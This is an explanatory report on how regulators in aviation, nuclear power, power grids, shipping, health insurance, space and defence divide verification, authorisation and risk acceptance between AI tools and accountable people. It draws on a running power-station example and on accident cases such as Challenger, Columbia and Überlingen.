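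The crack-screening tool raises a similar doubt. EASA puts the infrared inspection system at Level 1B because the inspector makes the final decision. But if the inspector opens only 29 of 1,000 images, the tool has in effect passed the other 971 without anyone approving each result. The firm could reply that the inspector signs for the whole inspection, and EASA warns against classifying a system by its small internal functions. Still, a Level 1B system makes no decisions of its own, so Level 2A or higher seems safer.

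A system at a low level can still carry a high risk. Another of EASA's examples is a system that predicts corrosion in particular parts of individual aircraft, so that planners can inspect some areas earlier and others later. It would be Level 1A if it only supplied information, 1B if it helped a planner choose inspection dates, and potentially 3A if it scheduled inspections by itself. At any of these levels, underestimating corrosion could delay a necessary inspection, so EASA also considers how serious a failure would be when it sets its requirements.

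### The state of the European rules

As of EASA's September 2026 paper, this framework consisted of guidance and proposals. EASA is developing the rules through task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, call for a general framework first and then changes to the rules for particular areas, such as aircraft maintenance and air traffic control.

EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains what EASA describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the high-risk requirements of the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would connect the general framework to existing aviation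 rules. EASA's September 2026 list of recent work included the first proposal but not the second.

EASA is revising the concept paper separately. It released a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposed issue adds Level 3 systems and more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The levels and examples above come from Issue 02, which EASA said was not yet definitive guidance.

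The formal proposal is more cautious than the range of levels might suggest. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that it would initially limit how critical an AI system's function could be, and would not permit systems to keep learning while in service. Developers would retrain a model offline and introduce the update through a controlled process. The restriction on learning in service helps with qualification, because test evidence for a model may not apply after further learning has changed it.

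Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* also reports an objection from the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots. The association wants people to remain the "sole decision-making authority" and cautions against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. Taken literally, this position would exclude Level 2A systems as well as more independent ones. If the association's concern is who has the final say, Level 2A may be acceptable, as long as pilots can override the system in practice.

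Rules for AI-based tools may be developed separately from both RMT.0742 and Issue 03. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation on EASA's plans for 2024 to 2027, shows these tools as a separate strand. Standards bodies are working on the same problem. *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also lists an aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, due for publication at the end of 2026.

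*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives for defining the conditions in which an AI component should work, but no regulatory guidelines specify the tools and methods developers can use to meet those objectives.

### When there is no time to check

Nuclear regulators have also linked reliance on AI to checking, with more attention to time. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (released 5 September 2024, according to CNSC), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) group AI systems by how significant a failure would be and how independently the AI operates. The paper states that it is not a requirement or guidance from any of the three.

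The regulators call for a robust verification process where an AI failure could seriously affect safety but people can verify the output before acting on it. Tools that help design or maintain safety systems may fall into this group. With an AI-optimised control or protection system, people may be unable to verify an output within a reasonable time. In that case, either the AI must work properly or more robust systems must limit the effects of its failure.

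This adds a practical condition to EASA's rule. If the plant needs a response in two seconds and checking a tool's output takes ten minutes, an organisation cannot promise to verify the outputs instead of qualifying the tool. The vibration engineer has days to check an estimate about the next outage, but would not have time to check the output if the tool could trip the generator.

The three regulators also recommend asking whether a tool could introduce a fault, whether it could miss an existing one, and whether people could verify its output by other means. These questions resemble those in the airborne software standards, but the regulators apply them to effects well beyond the tool itself. In one of their examples, an AI system analyses maintenance data from a reactor's turbine plant to decide whether the operator can do less maintenance. If the tool underestimates how much maintenance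 is needed, the turbine may shut down unexpectedly more often. Each shutdown could trip the reactor and put extra demand on its safety systems.

Qualification is difficult in such cases. The regulators wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. The test with 59 cracks is consistent with this, because it estimates a detection rate only for images like those in the test. A reactor operator would need to know how often the component will fail in service, including under conditions that nobody thought to test. The regulators suggest that operators may have to base their safety claims on the surrounding system, for example by using conventional equipment to keep the AI's outputs within a safe range.

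### The RegLab exercise

In 2025, regulators, plant operators and technology specialists worked through these problems using an invented case. The exercise was the first in a series called RegLab, which the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development coordinates. Seven countries took part, including the three behind the 2024 paper. According to the NEA's *International RegLab Project*, a RegLab is not a shortcut through regulation, and regulators do not endorse a technology by taking part.

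The participants imagined an AI system that monitors live data from many plant sensors and identifies behaviour outside the expected range. OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* lists four aims for it: detecting faults early, understanding and managing changing risks, scheduling maintenance according to risk, and justifying operation closer to the plant's limits.

The tool must meet very different requirements for these aims. If it only adds an early warning to the existing alarms, a missed fault leaves the plant roughly as well protected as before, as long as the crew stays equally alert. If the operator postpones maintenance or runs closer to a limit because the tool has found nothing wrong, a missed fault can leave the plant less safe than having no tool. The operator is then relying on the absence of a warning, like the inspector who reads only 29 images.

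Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes a mock case the group developed to cover safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection. A safety case is an operator's argument and evidence that a plant or system is safe enough. Safeguards here are measures to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Participants examined the mock case and the proposed AI use over two workshops, one in Toronto in October 2025 with about 30 people.

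The report appeared in 2026. Its requests came from the participants as a group, so they do not represent the regulators' position alone. The group asked for:

- independent verification of the data, with records that allow auditors to trace it;
- tight boundaries to stop the AI from operating outside the conditions it was trained on;
- several different and redundant safety barriers, especially when the AI's output would justify running closer to a limit.

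For high-stakes decisions, the participants suggested comparing the AI's output with fixed rules or a physics model, or using the AI only as a second analysis alongside conventional methods. A physics model can independently check the AI's output without a person repeating the work, and it may be fast enough for live monitoring. But if both use data from the same faulty sensor, they may produce the same wrong answer, so the data also need an independent check.

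OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* also says that AI systems should give measurable justifications for their results, which auditors can examine, but that explainability alone is not enough where a failure would have serious safety consequences. At the power station, an explanation might show that the 2% estimate depends mainly on one bearing's temperature. That would help the engineer decide what to check, but the temperature sensor could still be wrong.

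The participants did not settle what evidence people would need before relying on such a system. They saw considerable value in live monitoring but found it still hard to justify technically. They recommended that working groups draw up good practice for testing and validating AI, defining the limits of its use, and managing the remaining risks.

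## Authorisation: who may order or permit an action

An AI analysis that has passed these checks can count as evidence, but someone still has to order or permit the action it supports. Rules for reactors, aircraft, power grids, ships and health insurance specify who that is. They protect different things, from access to a set of controls to a captain's authority to make the final decision. Several nuclear powers have also said that people will continue to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

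### The steps of an authorisation

Suppose the power station's tool detects rising vibration one evening and recommends cutting the generator's output from 500 to 400 megawatts (MW). An authorisation would then go through five steps:

1. Recommendation: the tool proposes the cut, gives its reasons and estimates how long the station can wait.
2. Check against procedure: an operator confirms that the written procedure allows the cut in the generator's present state.
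3. Permission: the shift manager permits a cut to 400 MW within the next 15 minutes, once an operator has told the grid's control centre.
4. Execution: the operator enters the new setting.
5. Record: the log shows who permitted what, when, and on what information.

AI can do almost all of the first step. In the second, it can find the right procedure and compare its conditions with the plant's readings faster than a person can. But the operator or separate software with fixed limits should do the check, so that it is independent of the tool. If no procedure covers the situation, the tool can flag this and draft a new one, but someone with the power to issue procedures has to adopt it.

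At the third step, AI can only help the manager decide, for example by showing what would probably happen at 450 MW or with no cut. The permission should state a figure in megawatts and a time limit, because a manager who agrees to 400 MW has not agreed to 300, and a permission without a time limit could still be in the system the next morning.

Software could carry out the fourth step, probably with fewer typing errors than an operator. The main danger is that the permission goes out of date. If another power station fails ten minutes after the manager agrees, the grid may urgently need the 100 MW that the generator is about to give up. The software should recheck the manager's conditions just before it acts, and ask the manager again if they no longer hold.

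AI can also draft the record, which should include what the screen displayed. A name and a time alone would not show whether the manager saw the vibration data or just a button marked "approve".

### Where five industries draw the line

The last column of this table gives examples of AI support that seem compatible with each rule.

| Setting | What the rule keeps for a person | Who that person is | What AI may still do |
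|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Operating the reactor's controls; approving an emergency departure from the licence | A licensed operator or senior operator; for a departure, at least a senior operator | Recommend a change in power |
| US aviation | The final say on operating the aircraft | The pilot in command | Suggest a new route |
| North American power grids | Ordering a manual disconnection of customers | A certified system operator | Rank the areas to disconnect |
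| International shipping | Decisions needed for safety or to protect the sea | The ship's master | Plan the voyage |
| California health insurance | Denying, delaying or changing care as medically unnecessary | A licensed physician or another competent licensed clinician | Summarise the patient's records |

### Reactor controls

Section 50.54 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires the company that holds a nuclear plant's licence to let only licensed operators and senior operators manipulate the controls, with exceptions such as supervised trainees. The regulations define controls as apparatus that directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity, which determines whether the chain reaction grows or dies away. A plant director without an operator's licence may not use them, regardless of seniority or knowledge.

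Section 50.54 also lets a plant depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications (its binding operating limits) in an emergency, if the action is immediately necessary to protect public health and safety and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent". At least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that this means no one of lower rank may approve it.

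AI could affect whether this exception applies. A tool that searches every procedure in a second might find a permitted action that the crew would have missed, and the crew would then have no grounds for departing from the licence.

The NRC's recent reforms have changed more for new reactors than for existing ones. Part 53, which applicants for new reactors can choose instead of the older rules, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), an industry association. It introduces "generally licensed reactor operators", who are covered by a general licence if they meet its conditions, so the NRC does not license each one. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, links them to plants that do not rely on people to carry out core safety functions. The eCFR defines such an operator as an "individual", which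 seems to rule out software.

Part 53 keeps much of the old rule. According to eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (text as of July 2026), only operators, senior operators and generally licensed reactor operators may normally manipulate the controls. In an operating plant, a senior operator or a generally licensed reactor operator must approve an emergency departure in advance.

Part 53 has looser rules for equipment that is not part of the controls but can affect the reactor's power. At existing plants, staff may use such equipment only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. At a Part 53 plant, a licensed person only has to be monitoring plant conditions at the time.

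Even that requirement does not apply during load following, when a plant varies its output to match demand. Instead, a licensed person, an automated control system or an automatic protection system with extra-cautious settings must be able to immediately refuse any demand that might threaten safe operation. Part 53 therefore allows software to refuse a change in power without human approval, but not to approve a departure from the licence.

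In September 2026, the NRC also proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). NRC's *Proposed Part 57* describes separate rules for microreactors, which would let applicants include remote or autonomous operation in their designs. Power Magazine reports that these rules could allow one licensed operator to oversee a whole fleet of reactors. The rules would keep the role of operator, since the list of sections in NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors with Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) still includes operator licences. The NRC's final rule of October 2026 concerned a separate matter, the use of test data from government reactor programmes in licence applications (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

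It is less clear how far the older rules exclude AI. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2023) found that the US regulatory framework did not explicitly address AI or autonomous control. Plants were then using AI only in applications unrelated to safety.

The Southwest Research Institute later examined the gaps for the NRC. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that the institute found possible gaps in 71 regulatory guides, but that most of the requirements call for an action without specifying that a human must perform it. Conflicts with AI arise mainly where a rule states or implies that a human must act. A plant could therefore probably automate a routine test more easily than the approval of an emergency departure, which the rule assigns to a particular kind of person.

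### Pilots and ships' masters

Section 91.3 of the US aviation regulations makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and gives the pilot final authority over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as is needed to deal with it. The pilot doesn't need anyone else's approval to do this, unlike at a nuclear plant, where a senior operator must first approve any departure from the plant's licence. The pilot must send the regulator a written report only if the regulator asks for one.

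Final authority can be shared. On scheduled US airline flights, the pilot and a dispatcher on the ground are jointly responsible for planning the flight and releasing it. If the dispatcher accepts an AI tool's assessment that a route is safe, the pilot can still refuse to leave, and the dispatcher can refuse to release a flight that the pilot wants to make.

A ship's master has authority that the company operating the ship may not override. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) forbids the owner, charterer, operating company or anyone else from preventing a decision that the master considers necessary for safety at sea or to protect the marine environment. The International Safety Management Code requires the company to set out this "overriding authority" in its safety management system.

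Suppose a shipping company's AI tool plans a route along the edge of a storm to save a day. A master who judges the route unsafe may go around the storm, and the company may not forbid it. If the weather is fine and the master just prefers another route, the convention does not protect that choice.

In 2023, a working group of the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, agreed that even an autonomous ship should have a human master. The master might not need to be on board but should have the means to intervene.

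### Disconnecting customers and denying care

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the power grid. Its glossary defines an "operating instruction" as a command from the staff who run the grid in real time, which excludes discussion of options. An AI tool's list of three districts to disconnect is therefore not an operating instruction. Once a system operator orders the disconnection, the companies that receive the order must comply unless they physically cannot or doing so would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.

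NERC also requires certified operators in the control-room positions that affect reliability. Emergency plans must include manual disconnections that operators can complete in time to deal with the emergency. When AI assists operators, a grid company could therefore breach its own plan if an approval comes too slowly, even from the right person.

Health insurers in California review whether the treatments that doctors request are medically necessary. The state's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids AI and other software to deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician or another licensed health professional with the relevant competence must make that decision, after considering the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

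It is less clear whether AI may approve a treatment by itself. The ban mentions only denying, delaying and modifying, which suggests that automatic approvals are allowed. But the next sentence of the law reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, and an approval could count as one. Allowing automatic approvals fits the law's purpose better, because patients mostly need protection from wrongful refusals.

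Of the five sets of rules, only California's specifies what the person must consider before deciding. Under the others, a pilot or reactor operator could follow an AI recommendation without looking at the data behind it, unless another duty or the employer's procedures required a check.

### Guidance for the computers that run physical plant

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives more advice on how people should handle AI recommendations. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the pumps in a water treatment plant. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the guidance on 3 December 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the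 United Kingdom. It concentrates on machine learning, large language models and AI agents.

The agencies' strongest warning, in a table of risks, is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. By safety they mean the physical safety of people and property. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently, and that it can invent plausible but false information.

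In that wording, "such as" extends the warning beyond language models without making clear how far, and "almost certainly" stops short of a ban. A model can apparently still inform a safety decision, although the agencies also warn that false information could lead the people in charge to operate unsafely. Their objection is about reliability, so it would weaken if models became reliable enough, but they separately state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety.

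The agencies distinguish AI that advises from AI that acts. For the more passive, advisory systems, they suggest putting recommendations through the site's existing change management process. There, someone typically proposes a change to equipment or settings, engineers review its effects, someone with the authority to do so approves it, and staff test it and record the result. If the power station's tool suggested raising the threshold for a vibration alarm, staff would treat the suggestion as a change request, just as they would an engineer's proposal.

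If AI advice goes through the station's existing change management process, the station does not need a new approval route, and the same people keep the authority to decide. But change management often takes days, so it suits a new alarm setting better than a sudden fault. A tool that files fifty requests a day could also leave reviewers too little time for each.

The agencies are more cautious about AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. Where AI updates the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to create points where a person intervenes. The NSA (2025) press release states this advice more narrowly, as keeping a human in the loop for critical decisions. According to the guidance, however,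 some modern controllers already run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads and maintaining a known safe state.

Several of the technical recommendations would help enforce the line between advising and acting:

- Send data out of the OT network to the AI system, without giving the system lasting access back in.
- Log the AI system's decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines.
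- Give the operator, not the vendor, control over turning AI features off.
- Set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

Read-only access may be the most effective of these measures, because it prevents the tool from executing its own recommendation, whatever the staff think of it. The separate identity would let an investigator see whether the shift manager or the tool changed a setting.

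Staff must also be able to work without the tool. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, and they recommend training people to check its outputs against other evidence, such as temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

The guidance includes an invented business case much like the power station's. In it, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, reduce downtime by 25% and cut maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early. Missing a failure could be much more serious, so anyone using the example as a template should add that risk.

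According to its disclaimer, the guidance imposes no requirements and does not override existing legal obligations. A nuclear plant that adopted every recommendation would still have to obey the rules on licensed operators. A factory could let a language model make safety decisions without breaking any rule in the guidance, though it might well break safety laws.

### Seconds to act and no way to check

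An operator who has five seconds to respond to an AI recommendation, and no other instrument to compare it with, may have full authority to decide but cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Approving every recommendation would give the same results as letting the tool act by itself, but more slowly.

Pilots have faced a version of this problem for decades. When another aircraft comes too close, a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) tells the crew to climb or descend. TCAS uses fixed logic, not machine learning. The crew should respond within about five seconds and usually cannot verify the instruction first.

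On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, an air traffic controller told one crew to descend while their aircraft's collision avoidance system (TCAS) was signalling a climb. The crew followed the controller. The other aircraft was also descending, in response to its own TCAS, and the two collided, killing all 71 people on board both. Under international procedures, pilots must now follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

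The pilot still has the final authority, but regulators made most of the decision in advance. They judged that pilots would be safer following the system than deciding within seconds whether to follow it or a controller. They could make that judgement because engineers had tested the system's fixed logic extensively. An AI tool without comparable evidence would not justify the same rule.

Without such a rule, the operator should consider which mistake would cost more. Given the earlier figures for damage and lost output, the operator should follow an unverified recommendation to stop the generator if the chance of failure is above 4%. If a conventional alarm sounds and the tool recommends running on, the operator should follow that advice only if the chance of failure is below 4%, so the tool would have to be right more than 96% of the time in such situations. It could therefore be reasonable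 to stop the generator on the tool's recommendation alone, but much less reasonable to ignore an alarm on the same basis.

For some decisions, acting and waiting both carry serious risks. Disconnecting a district from the power grid can endanger people who depend on electrical medical equipment at home, while waiting can black out a whole region. In August 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators from both governments concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have stopped it from spreading. The local utility's operators didn't do this, partly because they didn't know their alarm software had failed. A grid operator who rejects every recommendation they cannot check may therefore do more harm than one who follows a well-tested tool.

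If an AI tool recommended an emergency departure from a reactor's licence, a senior operator would have to approve it. The rule does not explicitly require an independent check, so a "yes" given within two seconds could meet the approval requirement. The departure would also have to be reasonable and immediately necessary, and an operator who approved it that quickly could not know whether it was. If an action the licence permits, such as shutting down the reactor, would give adequate protection, the operator should choose that instead. An automatic protection system may already have shut the reactor down.

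## Risk acceptance: who may agree to run a known danger

When the shift manager allows the generator to keep running, people continue to work near a machine that, by the tool's estimate, has a 2% chance of failing before the next outage. At this power station, the director must agree to that risk.

An estimate of the danger describes how likely a failure is and how bad it would be, and more data can show it was wrong. Accepting the danger commits the station to living with it. Data cannot make that commitment true or false, but the commitment can be invalid, for example because the person who made it lacked the authority to make it.

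NASA defines risk acceptance as deciding to accept the risk that remains after taking the available measures whose benefits outweigh their costs. For risks to safety, it also expects a finding that people have done everything practical to remove or reduce the danger. Before accepting the 2%, the station director would therefore have to ask whether running at lower power or closing part of the turbine hall would reduce the danger.

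NASA's definition also covers risks that people accept without noticing. Suppose the tool displays only risks above 1%, and the station has 50 unrelated faults, each with a 0.9% chance of causing a failure. The screen shows none of them, yet the chance of at least one failure is about 36%. Whoever chose the 1% cut-off has in effect accepted that risk for the station. NASA requires managers to track how accepted risks add up. It also treats waiving a safety requirement or cancelling a promised test as a possible risk acceptance, even if the paperwork doesn't call it one.

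### Who must agree under NASA's rule

Section 2.3 of NASA's risk management requirements, NPR 8000.4C, makes project managers accountable for accepting the risks of their projects. A manager may delegate parts of the process, such as the analysis, but remains accountable for the decision.

The manager also needs the agreement of technical authorities, who are specialists in engineering, safety or health with formally delegated powers. They must concur that:

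- the technical case is sound;
- the manager has the authority to accept the risk;
- the risk is acceptable, given how NASA balances safety, mission success, cost and schedule.

A specialist could agree with some of these points and not others. For instance, they might agree with the 2% estimate but think the risk is too high for the director to accept without going to head office.

At NASA, if a danger threatens people, their official spokesperson and supervisory chain must formally consent on their behalf. Someone other than the project manager must therefore agree to expose astronauts or pilots to it. The Administrator, who heads the agency, consents for the general public. This consent is weaker because the public did not choose the Administrator as its representative.

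A technical authority who disagrees must send the decision up one level. Even when everyone agrees, the manager reports the accepted risk to the next level, so that managers there can see the total across several projects. The manager signs a form that sets out or refers to the case, the assumptions, the total risk and the reasons for accepting it. The technical authorities add their signatures and evaluations. NASA requires periodic reviews of the assumptions, because accepting the risk may no longer make sense if the assumptions change.

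NASA uses "risk acceptance criterion" to mean a rule that determines whether a manager has the authority to decide on a risk. An AI tool could easily misapply the term by treating it as a threshold below which a risk is automatically acceptable. If the director may accept risks of up to 3%, software can confirm that a 2% risk falls within that limit. The director may still refuse the risk, and may have to if the station is already running several others.

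Revision C took effect in April 2022. It was still on NASA's list of directives in May 2026, with an expiry date of 19 April 2027. NASA's *Updated Handbook Takes a Comprehensive and Integrated Approach to Risk Management* (2025) describes newer guidance on applying the requirements, but the guidance does not replace them.

### Challenger and Columbia

Two space shuttle accidents show why NASA does not leave these decisions to project managers alone. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it.

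The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching with the seals colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, reported that NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center challenged this advice. Thiokol's managers then talked privately. One of them told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its recommendation.

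The commission found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the original recommendation, the engineers' continuing opposition, or the recent problems with the seals. Marshall had imposed a formal launch constraint because of those problems and then waived it for six flights in a row, and no system required higher managers to consider the waivers. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the discussion on the eve of the launch.

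Under NASA's present rule, different people hold the engineering and management roles. Had it applied then, a technical authority who shared the engineers' view would have had to send the dispute up a level, and the crew's representatives would have had to consent to the risk. The rule still depends on people standing firm. If a technical authority gave way as Thiokol's vice-president did, the form would show agreement and the dispute would go no further.

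The commission's inquiry also showed how much an estimate of risk can depend on who makes it. The physicist Richard Feynman, one of its members, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one.

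The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven crew members. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and that managers had come to accept the strikes as a maintenance problem rather than a danger to the crew.

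During the flight, engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, which they needed to assess the damage. Managers expected them to show first that the images were necessary, and did not pursue the request. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when NASA would normally require proof that it was safe.

The engineers also used a computer model called Crater to predict the damage to the wing's heat-resistant tiles. Its developers had calibrated it on debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. Crater predicted that the foam might have gone through the tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because the model usually overestimated damage. Managers then heard that the shuttle was safe, but they heard few of the doubts about that conclusion. A better model might have helped, but someone also needed the standing to insist that NASA did not yet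 know enough to accept the risk.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule and the sole power to waive technical standards. NASA's present rule gives technical authorities less power. The manager still accepts the risk, and if a technical authority refuses to agree, the decision moves to someone more senior, who may accept the risk.

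### Graver risks and more senior signatures

In the US armed forces, the size of a risk determines who may accept it. The Department of Defense safety standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. An analyst therefore cannot establish by calculation alone that a risk is acceptable.

The standard combines four grades of severity with levels of probability to rate each risk as high, serious, medium or low. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) specifies who may accept risks at each rating. The programme manager may accept low and medium risks, a programme executive officer accepts serious ones, and the head of acquisition for the service, or for the whole department, accepts high ones. Before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, a representative of the people who will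 use the equipment must formally concur, and that representative must be at a level equivalent to the accepting official.

Suppose a failure of a military generator would cost $5 million without seriously injuring anyone. The standard would rate the severity as "critical", its second-highest grade. Using the example probabilities in its appendix, the estimate would determine who decides:

| Estimated chance of failure over the generator's life | Probability level | Risk rating | Who may accept it |
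|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Probable | High | Head of acquisition |
| 0.5% | Occasional | Serious | Programme executive officer |
| 0.05% | Remote | Medium | Programme manager |

If the true chance is 0.5% and an AI tool reports 0.05%, the programme manager can accept the risk without asking the users' representative. The tool's error changes who makes the decision, even though the tool has no authority to make it. Someone other than the manager should therefore check the estimate, because a low figure leaves the decision with the manager.

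The official who may accept a risk can also vary. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a rule for one of its test centres, lets the centre's commander accept high risks without consulting anyone outside, though the commander's staff must notify two higher safety offices within five working days. Lopez (2026), in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, reported that the Pentagon was reorganising its programme executive offices, which sit between programme managers and heads of acquisition, under "portfolio acquisition executives". These executives would presumably take over accepting the serious risks.

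The standard describes the probability of a software failure as very hard to determine, so it treats software differently. How thoroughly developers must analyse and test software depends instead on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has.

This method covers software that only advises people. Suppose a failure of the power station's generator could kill someone. If the software provides safety information but operators don't need to act on it to avoid an accident, developers must analyse the software's requirements and architecture and run in-depth safety tests. If operators must act immediately on what the software displays to prevent the accident, developers must also analyse its design and code.

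If developers skip any of this work, someone must take responsibility for the gap, even if no one has shown that the software is dangerous. The standard assigns the missing work a risk level, which would be medium for the tool that only informs and high for the one that calls for immediate action. The programme manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal risk assessment for acceptance. This approach suits AI because it makes missing evidence a risk that a named person has to accept. It is less clear what analysing the code would achieve for a neural network, whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers learned in training.

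GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists a 2023 amendment, Change 1, as the current version of the standard. Slides from 2024 for NDIA, a US defence industry association, report 62 gaps that reviewers found in it and describe plans for a possible revision.

### The authorising official

Special Publication 800-37 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out a similar decision for information systems. Before a federal agency runs a system, an authorising official decides whether the risk to the agency, other organisations, individuals and the country is acceptable. A representative may help choose how to respond to the risks, but the official cannot delegate the decision to accept them.

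NASA's rule is a little more flexible. A centre director may let a manager at the centre accept certain risks, but the director remains ultimately accountable. Under both rules, people remain responsible even if they assign the analysis to someone else.

An authorisation normally has an expiry date. If an agency monitors a system continuously and well enough, the official may replace that date with regular reviews, but must still understand and explicitly accept the risk of keeping the system running. NIST encourages agencies to use automated tools to prepare and update the documents for these decisions, because the tools save money and provide information faster.

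NIST also says that a tool may convey the terms of an authorisation as part of an "automated authorization decision". Given the ban on delegation, this more likely means that the tool only communicates the official's decision than that software can make it. The Aerospace Corporation's security requirements for space systems are clearer, because they require authorising officials to be federal employees.

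Using an AI tool can require two people to accept different risks. At NASA, an authorising official would accept the risk of running the tool as an information system, including the risk that an attacker could alter its data. A project manager would accept the risk of running the generator on the tool's advice. NASA requires the two to coordinate when a risk affects both, because altered data could make a dangerous generator look safe.

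### Risk-informed decisions

Nuclear regulators and NASA have long used complicated models to support decisions about risk. Their main method is probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts break an accident down into a sequence of events and estimate the probability of each.

Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power once every 20 years and has two emergency diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both will fail one time in 2,500, so the plant will lose all power about once in 50,000 years. A reviewer might notice that the generators share a fuel supply and estimate that bad fuel would stop both one time in 500. The plant would then lose all power about once in 8,300 years, or six times as often.

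The NRC describes its use of risk assessment results as "risk-informed", meaning that it considers them together with other factors. In a 1999 white paper, it defined a "risk-based" decision as one that rests solely on the numerical results, and it declined to endorse that approach.

NRC Regulatory Guide 1.174 applies this to changes that a plant proposes to its licensed design or operation. The NRC normally will not consider a change that would increase the frequency of reactor core damage by more than 1 in 100,000 per year. Staying under that limit is not enough for approval, because the change must also comply with the regulations or come with a request for an exemption, preserve several independent layers of protection, keep adequate safety margins, and include a plan for monitoring its effects. The independent layers matter partly because the analysts may have missed something, like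 the shared fuel supply.

NASA draws the same distinction between risk-based and risk-informed decisions. A risk-based decision relies mainly on a narrow set of model results. In a risk-informed decision, managers use a wider range of measures and discuss them with other considerations, such as past performance that the models do not capture. They must also record the alternatives they considered and the advantages and disadvantages of each.

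Other organisations use these labels differently. NIST (2016) calls the authorising official's choice "risk-based", although the official must consider many things besides a calculated risk. Checking whether the decision-maker may reject the option with the best figures is therefore safer than relying on the label.

### How far the precedent extends to AI

Risk-informed decision-making is a tested way for organisations to use a model while people still make the decision. The station director could treat the tool's 2% figure the way the NRC treats a risk assessment, as one piece of evidence among several. The director would not have to understand every calculation, since few officials who use a reactor's risk assessment could check all of it themselves.

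Specialists can still check it, because each event and probability appears separately. The reviewer who noticed the shared fuel supply could change one number and recalculate the total. If a neural network produces the 2% directly from vibration data, the reviewer may have no corresponding number to change. The network might also give an explanation that sounds right but does not describe how it reached the estimate.

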